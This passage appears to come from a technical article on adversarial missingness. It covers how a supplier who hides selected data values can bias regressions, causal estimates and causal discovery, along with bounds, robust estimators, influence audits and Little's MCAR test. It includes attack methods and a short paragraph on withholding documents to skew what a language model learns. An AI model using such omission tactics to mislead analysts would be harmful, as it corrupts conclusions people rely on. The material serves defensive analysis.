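MICE was the most resistant method of handling missing data, but the significance test overstates its resistance. On the full wine data, the alcohol coefficient was about 14 standard errors from zero. After the attack that targeted row deletion, the average p-value under MICE was 0.003, which corresponds to about three standard errors. The attack counts as a failure because the coefficient was still significant, even though most of the evidence for the effect was gone.

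The fitted coefficients moved in the same direction. Koyuncu and colleagues measured how far the coefficients were from the adversary's target by summing the absolute differences and dividing by the size of the target coefficients. On the housing data with MICE, the distance was 1.16 with random gaps and 0.27 under the attack on row deletion. On the wine data, the distances were 0.68 and 0.20. The measure is only a rough guide, because it adds coefficients in different units and density dominates the wine figure, but these results give little reason to think that MICE stopped the attack.

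The credit coefficient was only about 3.5 standard errors from zero before the attacks, and every attack in the table succeeded against every method of handling the missing data. As in the earlier results, moderate effects are the easiest to remove.

The modeller in these tests also didn't use MICE as its designers intended. *Exploiting the Data Gap* explains that the researchers analysed a single imputation for each mask as if it were real data, without pooling several imputations, and that pooling might weaken the attacks.

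One reason to doubt this is that each imputation relies on relationships in the same selected rows, so averaging several of them reduces random noise but leaves the bias in place. Pooling also widens the standard error to reflect uncertainty about the missing values, which makes a real effect more likely to appear insignificant. The wider standard error would at least make the modeller less confident that the coefficient is close to zero. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

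### Reversing a treatment effect

An adversary may want to create an effect rather than erase one. To test this, the researchers used records of 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed under 2 kg at birth. The treatment was being the heavier twin, and the outcome was death in infancy. Of the heavier twins, 16.08% died, compared with 17.69% of the lighter twins, so the true average treatment effect was −1.61 percentage points.

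To imitate an observational study, the researchers randomly kept one twin from each pair and fitted models to half of the resulting table. The adversary wanted the modeller to estimate an effect of +10 points, which would suggest that being heavier is dangerous. It could hide only the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, so the treatment and outcome stayed visible.

How can gaps in background variables change the effect of something else? In a linear regression with the treatment as one of the predictors, the estimated effect is

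$$\hat\tau = (\bar y_1-\bar y_0)-\sum_k \hat\gamma_k\,(\bar x_{1k}-\bar x_{0k}).$$

The first bracket is the raw difference in death rates, which the adversary cannot change. The sum corrects for background differences between the groups, where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the coefficient of background variable $k$. To turn −1.6 into +10, the filled data must make it look as if the heavier twins' backgrounds put their death rate 11.6 points below the lighter twins'. The regression then attributes to their weight the deaths that this supposed advantage should have prevented.

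Twins share a pregnancy, so the true averages of these two variables should differ between the heavier and lighter twins only by chance. But an adversary could hide short pregnancies among the heavier twins and long ones among the lighter twins. Mean imputation would then fill in longer pregnancies for the heavier twins and shorter ones for the lighter twins, creating the difference the adversary needs. Since the adversary can also see which twins died, it can strengthen the apparent link between a short pregnancy and death.

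#### Results with four estimators

The simulated modeller used logistic regression and mean imputation. The researchers then applied the masks to four other estimators: a linear model; T-Net, which trains a separate neural network for each treatment group; TARNet, which gives both groups some shared layers; and a causal forest, which combines many decision trees. They also varied the share of rows that the adversary controlled. The estimates below, in percentage points, are averages over five trials in which the modeller used mean imputation.

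| | 100% of rows | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 10.52 | 8.49 | 7.26 | 1.62 |
| T-Net | 10.42 | 7.44 | 3.67 | −1.50 |
| Linear | 9.86 | 10.10 | 6.29 | 2.26 |
| Causal forest | 7.65 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 1.54 |
| Share of the two columns hidden | 7.2% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

With full access, the adversary came within about 0.5 points of its goal for three of the four estimators by hiding only 7.2% of the values in two columns. Both neural networks were misled at least as badly as the linear model, so using a more flexible model didn't protect the modeller. The causal forest was misled less, but its estimate still had the wrong sign.

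With a quarter of the rows, the effect was much weaker. Three estimators still had the wrong sign, but none exceeded 2.3 points. T-Net's estimate of −1.50 happened to be almost exactly right.

With random gaps, the linear and causal-forest estimates stayed between −1.65 and −1.25 points at every level of access. The neural networks' estimates varied more, from −4.7 to −1.72 for T-Net and from −1.0 to 0.04 for TARNet. We should therefore compare each attack with the same estimator's random-gap result as well as with the truth. With 25% access, T-Net's estimate was −3.98 under random gaps and −1.50 under the attack, a difference of about 2.5 points. Under an ordinary MNAR rule, in which the chance of hiding a value depended on the value itself, the estimates again stayed much closer to the truth than under the attack.

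The missingness rates in the table are for the whole dataset. At 50% and 25% access, the adversary hid about half of the values in the two columns of the rows it controlled. A modeller who counted missing values separately for each source would find about half of these values missing from one supplier and none missing from the others.

The attack also inflated the estimates when the modeller used MICE or a causal forest that can split on whether a value is missing. By contrast, attacks built for mean imputation rarely succeeded against MICE in the regression tests. The difference may be partly because an adversary can raise an average by several points without having to move any p-value past a threshold.

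Doubly robust estimators combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment, and they give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, which studies added records, points out that this property protects against modelling errors but not against someone who strategically selects the data.

The twins experiment is unrealistic in one respect. If each twin in a pair was equally likely to be selected, the treatment was effectively randomised, and the modeller didn't need to adjust for background variables. The raw difference in death rates would usually fall within about two points of the truth, whatever the adversary hid. In a real observational study, the modeller has to adjust because the raw difference may be misleading.

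### Choosing a treatment

The case against mean imputation is strong. It distorts relationships even without an adversary, it was the easiest missing-data method to attack, and every attack in the transfer tests succeeded against it. Row deletion resists attacks designed for mean imputation, but it lets an adversary exploit missing values in any column the model uses, even a minor one.

MICE withstood the attacks best, but they were designed for other methods. An adversary who simulated MICE directly might be more effective. Koyuncu and colleagues list multiple imputation, nearest-neighbour imputation and generative models as targets for future work.

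Some generative models estimate the missingness mechanism together with the data. Koyuncu and colleagues expect these models to offer some resistance, but note that each needs restrictive assumptions about the gaps. One family assumes that hidden and visible variables are independent within each pattern of gaps. The manufacturer's rule breaks this assumption completely, because it hid the illness only in rows where it matched the solvent column.

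Comparing methods of handling missing data is more useful than trusting any one of them. Under the attack on mean imputation in the housing data, the average p-value for income was 0.79 with mean imputation and practically zero with row deletion. A modeller who ran both would have good reason not to report that income is irrelevant. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, because attacks designed for row deletion succeeded against both in all three datasets.

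No single imputation method is best for all data. *PAIR-CI* (2026) tested methods for detecting links between variables on difficult simulated data, with 500 rows and 30% to 50% of values missing in a way that depended on the hidden values. In five of six simulated structures, linear imputation produced a false link at most 1.5% of the time. It failed in the sixth, which had strongly non-linear relationships. A version of MICE based on random forests did better there, but still found false links 57% to 82% of the time, and its false-link rate reached 83% in a linear structure. To choose well, a modeller would need to know the form of the relationships, which is often what the analysis is meant to find out.

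In related work outside Koyuncu's group, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that structured errors in about 5% of the data could severely damage machine-learning pipelines, including ones with a data-cleaning step (*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*). They studied data errors in general, so their result is weak evidence of how much damage missing values alone would do.

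Better methods can reduce the damage but can't eliminate it. In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who sees the whole table and may erase a fixed share of each column. They proved that no estimator can guarantee that its error will shrink to zero, even if the predictors are normally distributed, the data are unlimited and the adversary hides no outcomes.

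## How far omission can move an estimate, compared with adding or altering records

An adversary who can only hide data has fewer options than one who can forge it. How much this protects the modeller depends on the estimate, the distribution of the data and how freely the adversary can choose what to hide.

### Four ways to corrupt a table

A supplier can add false records, remove true ones, replace true values with false ones, or hide individual entries. Removing a record affects a likelihood fit in the same way as blanking its whole row, but a blank row shows the modeller that something is missing. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing it and adding a false one.

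We can use the manufacturer's 1,000 records to compare how much manipulation each method requires. The manufacturer could make the solvent and the illness look unrelated in any of the following ways.

| Action | Records affected |
|---|---|
| Hide the illness entry in yes-yes pairs only | 375 |
| Hide the illness entry equally in both kinds of matching pair | 600 |
| Add false records, half of each mixed pair | 600 |
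| Change the illness entry in matching pairs | 300 |

Forging records helps the manufacturer surprisingly little here compared with hiding them. It would have to add at least as many records as it would otherwise hide, and altering records would take only a fifth fewer than the most efficient way of hiding them.

Adding records to causal discovery data can also create an arrow that does not exist. Suppose 1,000 workers are split evenly among the four pairs of solvent exposure and illness, so the two are unrelated. Adding 64 false matching pairs is enough to make a chi-squared test reject independence at the 5% level, so a method such as PC would keep the link. An adversary who can only remove records gets the same result by dropping 62 mixed pairs.

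With continuous measurements, adding records can move an estimate much further than omitting them. In 1,000 rows of two independent standard normal variables, adding one false row with both values at 100 raises the correlation from about zero to 0.91. Removing the 100 rows whose two values have the most negative products raises it only to about 0.24. One false row can have such a large effect because continuous values can lie arbitrarily far from the true data, which yes-or-no values cannot. Adding records can also create combinations of values that never occur in the true data, which omission cannot do.

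### The most that removal can do to a mean

Suppose an adversary removes a share $e$ of the records. Let $c$ be 1 for a record that stays and 0 for one that goes, so that the average of $c$ is $1-e$. If the full data have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, removal shifts the mean by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[cX]}{1-e}-\mu=\frac{\mathbb{E}[cX]-\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mu}{1-e}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,X)}{1-e}.$$

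A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $c$ is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so

$$|\text{shift}|\le\frac{\sigma\sqrt{e(1-e)}}{1-e}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{e}{1-e}}.$$

Removing 10% of the records can move the mean by at most a third of a standard deviation. This bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and for any finite table if the standard deviation is calculated from the full table.

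Some data reach the limit exactly. If 10% of workers are ill and the adversary removes all their records, the illness rate falls from 0.1 to 0. This fall of 0.1 equals the limit, which is a third of the original standard deviation of 0.3.

The $\sigma$ in the formula is the standard deviation of the full data, including the hidden records. In the same example, every visible worker is healthy after the removal, so the visible standard deviation is zero. A modeller who used it would wrongly conclude that removal could not have changed anything. To use the bound, the modeller needs to learn the full data's standard deviation from another source.

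Removing 10% of the records of a standard normal variable can shift its mean by at most about 0.195, which happens when the adversary removes the top or bottom tenth. Adding false records can shift the mean by any amount. If false records make up 10% of the final table and all have the value $-v$, the mean falls by $0.1v$, and the adversary chooses $v$.

### What robust estimators fix

A few extreme values can badly distort a mean, and robust estimators limit the damage. The median is the most familiar of these. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging. Here is how far each moves on standard normal data.

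| Estimator | Top tenth hidden | False values, far below, make up a tenth of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.195 | no limit |
| Mean after trimming a tenth from each end | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Median | −0.126 | −0.140 |

Robust estimators remove most of the advantage of adding false records but do much less against omission. When the top tenth of values is missing, the median still moves almost two-thirds as far as the mean, and more data would not correct this shift.

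For the median, removing $k$ values from the top of a dataset is equivalent to adding $k$ false values far below everything else. The table's figure for addition, 0.140, is slightly larger than the 0.126 for omission because a tenth of the final dataset is a ninth of the original one. A robust estimator works by giving remote values little influence, but omission may leave no remote values to discount. The remaining values are all true and may look ordinary.

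The same contrast appears with maximum likelihood. Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf prove that, for a single variable and a correct model, hiding can only move the fit a limited distance. Let $c(x)$ now be the chance that a value $x$ stays visible. In large samples, the fitted distribution $P_{\text{fit}}$ and the true one $P$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{fit}},P)^2\le 2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[c(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[c(X)]^2},$$

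where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the adversary removes a share $e$ outright, the right-hand side is $2e/(1-e)$, twice the square of the factor in the bound on the mean. For 10% it limits the distance to 0.47. The true figure for a normal variable with known variance and its top tenth missing is about 0.08, so the guarantee is loose, and it is empty once the adversary hides a third of the values. It is also unclear whether it extends to several variables, which is where the attacks on causal graphs and regressions take place. A single false value, by contrast, can move the likelihood fit as far as the adversary wants.

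The two researchers propose a different estimator, which replaces KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between distributions that limits the influence of any single value. The estimator tolerates false records well but still converges to a wrong answer under selective hiding. In their example with a normal mean and 10% contamination by hiding, its error quickly levels off at around 0.1.

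### A supplier who controls only part of the data

So far the adversary has seen the whole table and picked the most damaging records. A supplier may instead control only some of the records, with no say over which ones. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, model this in two ways. In both, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data has only random gaps, with each value visible with probability $q$. Under arbitrary contamination, which adapts a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the remaining share $\varepsilon$ can be anything, including false values. Under realisable contamination, it consists of true values that the adversary may hide by any rule.

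For a single variable, realisable contamination comes down to a condition on $c(x)$:

$$q(1-\varepsilon)\;\le\;c(x)\;\le\;q(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon.$$

Every value has at least the lower chance of appearing, because the adversary does not control every record. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an income survey for which official records give the true earnings of people who did not respond. People with low or high incomes responded less often, but the response rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.85 at every income level, which fits the model with $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $q=0.8$.

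Limits like these restrict the damage a great deal. If $c(x)$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, the covariance argument above gives

$$|\text{shift}|\le\sigma\,\frac{b-a}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

For the income survey, this is 0.175 standard deviations. Without the limits on $c(x)$, a survey with 40% of its answers missing could be off by up to 0.82 standard deviations.

The phrase "control 10% of the data" can describe two different adversaries. On standard normal data, an adversary who can choose which tenth of the table to hide can move the mean by 0.195 by hiding the largest values. An adversary who controls a random tenth can do little better than hide the positive values in it, which moves the mean by about 0.04. Hiding the whole top tenth is not realisable contamination for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, because it leaves those values no chance of appearing.

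#### How fast the error can shrink

Ma and colleagues work out the smallest error that any method can guarantee against the worst adversary of each kind. The answer depends on the effective contamination level

$$\kappa=\frac{\varepsilon}{q(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which compares the adversary's share with the visible part of the rest. The table gives the squared error due to contamination, in units of $\sigma^2$ and up to constant factors. Ordinary sampling error comes on top and shrinks in the usual way. Here $n_{\text{eff}}=nq(1-\varepsilon)$ is the expected number of visible records outside the adversary's control.

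| True distribution | Arbitrary contamination | Realisable contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | $\kappa$ | the smaller of $\kappa^2$ and $\kappa$ |
| Tails no heavier than normal | $\kappa^2\ln(1/\kappa)$ | the smaller of $\kappa^2$ and $\ln(1+\kappa)$ |
| Normal | $\kappa^2$ | $\ln^2(1+\kappa)/\ln n_{\text{eff}}$ |

In the first row, with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and no random gaps, the guaranteed error is around 0.1 standard deviations if the adversary can forge data and around 0.01 if it can only hide data.

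Arbitrary contamination also has a breaking point: once $\varepsilon$ reaches $q/(1+q)$, which is one half if there are no random gaps, no method guarantees a finite error. The false records can then be as numerous as the visible true ones, so the modeller cannot tell which group is real. Hiding records has no such breaking point, and the error stays finite even when the adversary controls most of the data, provided that enough other records remain.

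In the last row, where the true distribution is normal and the adversary only hides values, the error surprisingly shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

#### Why the tails give the adversary away

Suppose the variance is 1 and the true mean is $\theta_0$, and the modeller is considering a wrong mean, $\theta_0+\delta$. The ratio between the two normal densities at $x$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\delta(x-\theta_0)-\tfrac12\delta^2\right).$$

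The ratio of the two densities is close to 1 near the centre, so the adversary can disguise one distribution as the other by hiding a few values. Further out, the ratio grows exponentially. The adversary can vary the chance of showing a value by a factor of at most $1+\kappa$, so the disguise fails at a distance of roughly $\ln(1+\kappa)/\delta$ from the mean. A sample of $n$ values from a normal distribution extends to about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The modeller can therefore rule out errors larger than about $\ln(1+\kappa)/\sqrt{\ln n}$, up to a constant factor, which agrees with the table. Ma and colleagues prove that no method improves on this rate. The same feature of normal tails prevented the manufacturer from erasing a Gaussian correlation exactly.

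One simple estimator that exploits the tails is the average of the largest and smallest visible values. Suppose a supplier hides a random half of the positive values from a standard normal distribution. The visible mean approaches −0.27 as the table grows, while the error in the average of the extremes shrinks, typically from −0.10 with 1,000 records to −0.07 with a million and −0.06 with a billion.

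These figures describe only the systematic error. With 1,000 records, the average of the extremes also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. It would still be closer to the truth than the biased mean about two times in three, but in some samples it would be much further off. Ma and colleagues give a second estimator with much less random error. For each candidate mean, it finds the distribution closest to the visible data among those that hiding could have produced. It then picks the candidate whose distribution is closest. Its systematic error still shrinks only at the logarithmic rate.

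The average of the smallest and largest values is close to the worst choice against forgery, because one false value can move it without limit. The median resists forgery better but omission worse. A modeller who worries about both kinds of attack therefore can't just pick the estimator usually called most "robust".

This result requires the distribution to be exactly normal far out in the tails, where there are few data to check this. If the modeller knows only that the tails are no heavier than normal, the second row of the table applies and the error never reaches zero, because a distribution with some of its values thinned out may also be a plausible true distribution. I wouldn't rely on this result for incomes, reaction times or pollution levels, which aren't normal.

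### Many variables, limited computing time and honest error bars

Ma and colleagues extend the result to linear regression with normal noise and hidden outcomes. The error again shrinks to zero as long as the predictors are reasonably spread out. Three papers from 2026 address how much data and computing such estimates need, and how certain the modeller can be of them.

Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, study records that are either complete or entirely missing. For the means of $d$ independent normal variables with known, equal variance and a fixed level of contamination, the number of records needed for an error of $\rho$ is roughly

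$$d\,e^{1/\rho^2}.$$

The method that achieves this is too slow to run when there are many variables. Fast methods of several widely used types need roughly $d^{1/\rho^2}$ records, and the researchers describe a fast algorithm that comes close to that number. If all the constants are set to 1, then with $d = 20$ variables and an error of $\rho = 0.5$ standard deviations, the slow method needs about 1,100 records and the fast methods need 160,000.

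A similar gap appears when the modeller estimates the covariance matrix, which matters for causal discovery because Gaussian methods learn the graph from that matrix. The gap does not appear in linear regression with standard normal predictors and normal noise. There, minimising a simple convex function comes close to the best possible error in reasonable time, even if the chance that a value is missing depends on both the predictors and the outcome.

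This does not contradict the impossibility result in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*. The adversary in that paper sees the whole table before choosing what to erase, whereas here every row keeps some minimum chance of appearing.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, find the same gap and show how an adversary creates it. Along one direction, unknown to the modeller, the true mean is $\delta$ instead of 0. The adversary uses part of its budget to hide values so that, over a wide central interval, the visible density has exactly the shape it would have if the mean were 0. It then makes tiny adjustments near the centre until the averages of the values, their squares, their cubes and many higher powers also match those for a mean of 0. A fast algorithm that relies on such averages detects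 nothing unusual in any direction. The tails still differ, but finding the direction in which they differ takes an enormous search or an enormous sample. These lower bounds apply to broad families of algorithms but don't rule out every fast method.

#### Confidence intervals

An estimate that converges is of limited use if the modeller can't say how close it is to the true value. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) works out the shortest interval that reliably contains a normal mean. The table shows how the interval's length depends on the number of records, $n$, when a fixed share of the data is missing.

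| What the modeller knows | Gaps are really random | Gaps are selective |
|---|---|---|
| The contamination level, with or without the spread | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ |
| Only the spread | $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ |
| Neither | does not shrink | does not shrink |

Going from 1,000 records to a million makes $1/\sqrt n$ about 32 times smaller. It reduces $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ by less than a third.

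The middle column is bad for honest suppliers, because a modeller who can't rule out selective hiding has to report the wide interval even if every gap is innocent. A supplier can therefore help the modeller far more by proving how the gaps arose than by providing extra records.

The bottom row never shrinks because different true distributions can produce the same visible data. Suppose 10% of the values are missing and the visible ones follow a standard normal distribution exactly. They could come from a standard normal variable with random gaps, or from a normal variable with mean 0.108 and standard deviation 1.055 from which a supplier has hidden values by rejection sampling. A mean of −0.108 is equally possible, so an interval that allows for such suppliers must be more than 0.2 wide, however many records arrive.

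### How few records can matter

The results so far concern fractions of the records in a large table. In a particular dataset, removing very few records can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

Testing every possible omission is impractical. A table with 400 records has more than a billion subsets of four, and at one second per analysis, testing them all would take over 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives a shortcut.

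1. Give every record a weight of 1 and run the analysis once.
2. Calculate how fast the result would change if each record's weight changed slightly. Call this rate $\psi_i$ for record $i$.
3. Estimate the effect of dropping a set of records as minus the sum of their $\psi_i$.
4. Sort the records by $\psi_i$ and drop those that push the result furthest in the direction of interest.
5. Run the analysis again without them.

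The second step uses the implicit function theorem, as BLAMM does to train its attacks, so defenders and attackers here share the same tool. In a regression on one centred predictor, with $x_i$ the predictor and $r_i$ the residual, the rate is

$$\psi_i=\frac{x_i\,r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

A record therefore has a lot of influence when both its predictor and its residual are large.

The last step matters because the earlier ones are approximate. If the second run overturns the conclusion, the modeller has shown, without approximation, that omitting those records is enough to change it. If it doesn't, a more damaging set of records may still exist.

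#### What the method found in economics

Broderick and colleagues applied their method to several published studies, including a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to the loans lowered business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant.

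The sign change from dropping a single household is less surprising than it sounds, because the original estimate was already less than one standard error from zero. If the two groups were about the same size, that household's profit must have been some $40,000 away from its group's average. Dropping it also cut the standard error almost in half, to 3.19. The other result is harder to dismiss, because dropping fewer than one household in a thousand changed the finding from "no clear effect" to "a clear benefit".

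In a trial of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health, including precisely estimated ones. Other results held up when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Trimming extreme outcomes from a Mexican study of cash transfers did not necessarily make its results less sensitive to such removals.

#### Why a large sample is no protection

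The researchers trace this sensitivity to a ratio of signal to noise. Let $\Delta$ be the change that would overturn the conclusion, and let $s$ be the estimate's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records. According to the approximation, dropping a share $\alpha$ can overturn the conclusion when

$$\frac{\Delta}{s}\le T_\alpha,\qquad\text{with}\quad T_\alpha\le\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

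The quantity $T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the distribution of influences. Its upper limit comes from the same kind of argument as the bound on the mean.

Standard errors shrink as $N$ grows, but $s$ and $T_\alpha$ approach fixed values. If the predictor and the noise are both normal, $T_\alpha$ for 1% of the records is about 0.039. With 10,000 records, dropping the worst 1% moves the slope by about 3.9 standard errors, whereas dropping a random 1% typically moves it by a tenth of a standard error. With a million records, dropping the worst 1% moves it by about 39 standard errors. So even when a huge dataset gives a tiny p-value, omitting a small, well-chosen set of records could reverse the conclusion. This can happen even if the model is correct and the data contain no outliers.

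Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding fragile results. They suggest treating them as less likely to hold in slightly different populations.

The method tests the effect of dropping records that are present, but a modeller who suspects the supplier is worried about records that are already gone. A fragile result still shows that a small omission could have produced it. A stable result is less reassuring, because after a successful attack the estimated effect may be close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, and dropping a few more records would leave it there.

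### Exact searches

Checks of this kind are now called "robustness auditing". *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) uses the term for methods that estimate or certify how stable a fit is when any $k$ records are removed. The shortcut is not enough for a certificate, which has to cover every possible set of $k$ records.

A greedy search improves on the shortcut by dropping the most influential record, recalculating, and repeating. It can still fail because records interact. Three records may change the estimate a lot when dropped together but hardly at all when dropped individually, so the search may start with a different record, and it never restores a record it has dropped.

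Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a single regression coefficient. They start from an identity for the change caused by dropping a set $S$:

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i\,r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the dropped records' influences, and the denominator is the variation in the predictor that remains. Dropping records with extreme predictor values shrinks the denominator and so gives the other records more weight, which the shortcut ignores.

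To find the set of $k$ records whose removal would change the estimate most, the algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the size of that change. It scores each record as $x_ir_i+\eta x_i^2$, selects the $k$ records with the highest scores, and calculates the change from removing them. It then repeats these steps with the calculated change as the new $\eta$. The researchers prove that this process reaches the true optimum, and in their main benchmarks it never took more than six rounds. Finding such a set of 100,000 records out of a million took less than a fifth of a second.

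In two of seven trials, the Mexican loan study and six similar ones, removing a single record reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change, though often by removing the wrong records. In a trial from Mongolia, it chose wrongly early on and stayed well short of the true maximum.

The method is exact only for values that it adjusts once, before the search, by subtracting from the outcome and the predictor whatever the other variables explain. A real regression would recalculate these values as records are dropped. For the manufacturer's 1,000 records, with the averages subtracted once and kept fixed, the formula gives 600 as the number of removals needed to erase the solvent's effect. But dropping 375 yes-yes pairs is enough when the regression refits its intercept after each removal, so a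 modeller cannot treat 600 as a guaranteed minimum.

Even data nobody has tampered with contain a set of records whose removal would change the estimate most, so a large influence isn't evidence of tampering. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives how large this maximum influence should be by chance in linear regression. In large samples, it follows a heavy-tailed distribution if the set's size is fixed, so very large values are not especially rare. If the set grows with the sample, the distribution has lighter tails. A modeller can use these results to judge whether a few records influence an estimate more than chance would explain.

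### Choosing what a neural network learns from

The same question arises for neural networks, but the exact formulas mostly no longer apply. A network's fitted weights may not be the unique solution of a smooth equation, and retraining on slightly different data can change them in many ways at once. Konrad and Kuschnig note that influence-based approximations are unreliable for sets of records and for extreme influence.

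Their method still works when only the last step is a regression. In one test, a fixed language model turned 5,749 pairs of sentences into measures of similarity, and a regression on those measures predicted how people had rated each pair. For one pair with a predicted score of 0.81, the adversary would have to remove 2,545 training pairs, or 44% of the data, to push the prediction above 1, the top of the scale. This result was far less fragile than those of the loan studies. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use such calculations to choose which records to remove in order to steer a model, and they argue for making the weaknesses visible.

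Large language models learn mainly by maximising the likelihood of text, so the theorem about the likelihood's peak has an analogue for them. With enough capacity and data, a model fits the text it receives rather than all the text that exists, and omitted documents leave no blank to show that something is missing.

The share of the whole corpus that is withheld is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose a billion documents include 200 about the solvent, of which 160 report harm and 40 report none. A supplier who withholds 120 of the 160 makes the evidence look evenly divided while removing about one document in eight million. The bound on removal applies to each question separately, and for this question the supplier has removed 60% of the data. It is less certain that the trained model would describe the evidence as balanced, since its answer may also depend on documents about similar chemicals.

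## What tests on the data can and cannot reveal

Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) write that standard defences against data poisoning (data cleaning, outlier detection and robust training) do not apply to adversarial missingness, because the attacker changes nothing in the visible data. This is right for checks on single values but too strong for checks that compare groups of rows. An audit with independent data works against omissions as well as forgeries.

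### Checks on single records

Suppose the manufacturer could forge records and added 600 false mixed pairs to its 1,000 true records. The table would then have 1,600 complete rows, 400 of each kind. If it instead hides 600 illness entries, 400 complete rows remain, 100 of each kind. The proportions are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the proportions in the complete rows can't distinguish the two attacks.

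If the measuring device signs each value, a signature check will reject all 600 forgeries, but every value left after the omission will pass. A supplier might instead copy genuine mixed records, since the copies would carry valid signatures. A search for repeated record numbers or timestamps would find the copies but would not detect an omission.

Range checks and outlier screens flag values that are impossible or very unusual. They easily catch the single false row with both values at 100 that raised a correlation from zero to 0.91, but they miss forged yes-or-no answers, which look the same as real ones.

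Hiding data can make a table look cleaner. In the exact attack on two normal variables with a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the visible values in each column falls from 1 to 0.63. Among 1,000 values, we would expect two or three to lie more than 3 units from the mean before the attack and practically none after it, so an outlier screen would have less to flag.

### Little's test

The next check is whether the gaps depend on the data, usually using a test that the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. If data are MCAR, the average of a visible column should be about the same under every mask. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a guide to analysing student grades, states the null hypothesis as one set of means for all masks and the alternative as a separate set for each mask.

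Let $n_m$ be the number of rows with mask $m$, and $\bar x_m$ the averages of the columns it shows. Let $\hat\mu_m$ and $\hat\Sigma_m$ be the overall means and covariance matrix of those columns, as estimated from the whole dataset. The statistic, which *Metric Hub* (2026) includes in a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, is

$$D=\sum_m n_m\,(\bar x_m-\hat\mu_m)^\top\,\hat\Sigma_m^{-1}\,(\bar x_m-\hat\mu_m).$$

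Each term measures how far the averages under one mask are from the overall means, relative to their usual spread. Under MCAR, $D$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of visible columns summed over all masks, minus the number of columns in the table.

The manufacturer's table has two masks, one showing X and Y and the other showing only X. The test therefore has 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 degree of freedom and rejects MCAR at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds 3.84. Because X is never missing, $D$ depends only on whether the average of X differs between rows with and without Y. The results for three of the hiding rules from earlier sections are below.

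| Illness entries that the manufacturer hides | Little's statistic | Result of the likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 yes-yes and 300 no-no | 0 | no link (false) |
| 375 yes-yes | 600 | no link (false) |
| A random 80% of exposed workers' entries | about 667 | the true link |

The original attack also passes this test, with a perfect score, because half the workers in the 400 complete rows handled the solvent, as did half of those in the other 600. The smaller attack, which hides 225 fewer values, fails badly because every worker with a missing illness entry handled the solvent.

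The third rule gets the worst score even though it doesn't harm a likelihood fit. The rule is MAR but not MCAR, and the test doesn't show whether a departure from MCAR matters. Many datasets that nobody has tampered with would also fail the test, so a rejection is a reason to check which columns differ between masks, but it is not in itself evidence of tampering.

If the manufacturer blanks both columns in the same 600 rows, only one missingness pattern contains any observed values. The test then has 2 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom, so the modeller cannot run it. The test also cannot detect false records that are complete, because they have no missing values to examine.

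### What no MCAR test can detect

Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, worked out exactly which departures from MCAR a test can detect, which bears on whether a better test could have caught the original attack. Detectability depends on whether the visible data under the different masks are compatible, meaning that a single distribution of full rows could have produced all of them.

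MCAR data are always compatible, because the true distribution accounts for all the masks. If the data are compatible but not MCAR, we could draw full rows from a distribution that accounts for all the masks, then apply the masks at random with the same frequencies. The resulting data would be MCAR and have exactly the same distribution as the original data. Any test must therefore reject both equally often, so its chance of detecting the departure from MCAR can't exceed its false-alarm rate.

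Berrett and Samworth give a simple example. Someone draws values from a standard normal distribution and hides the negative ones. The visible values look just like a sample drawn from only the right-hand half of the bell curve, with half the values missing at random.

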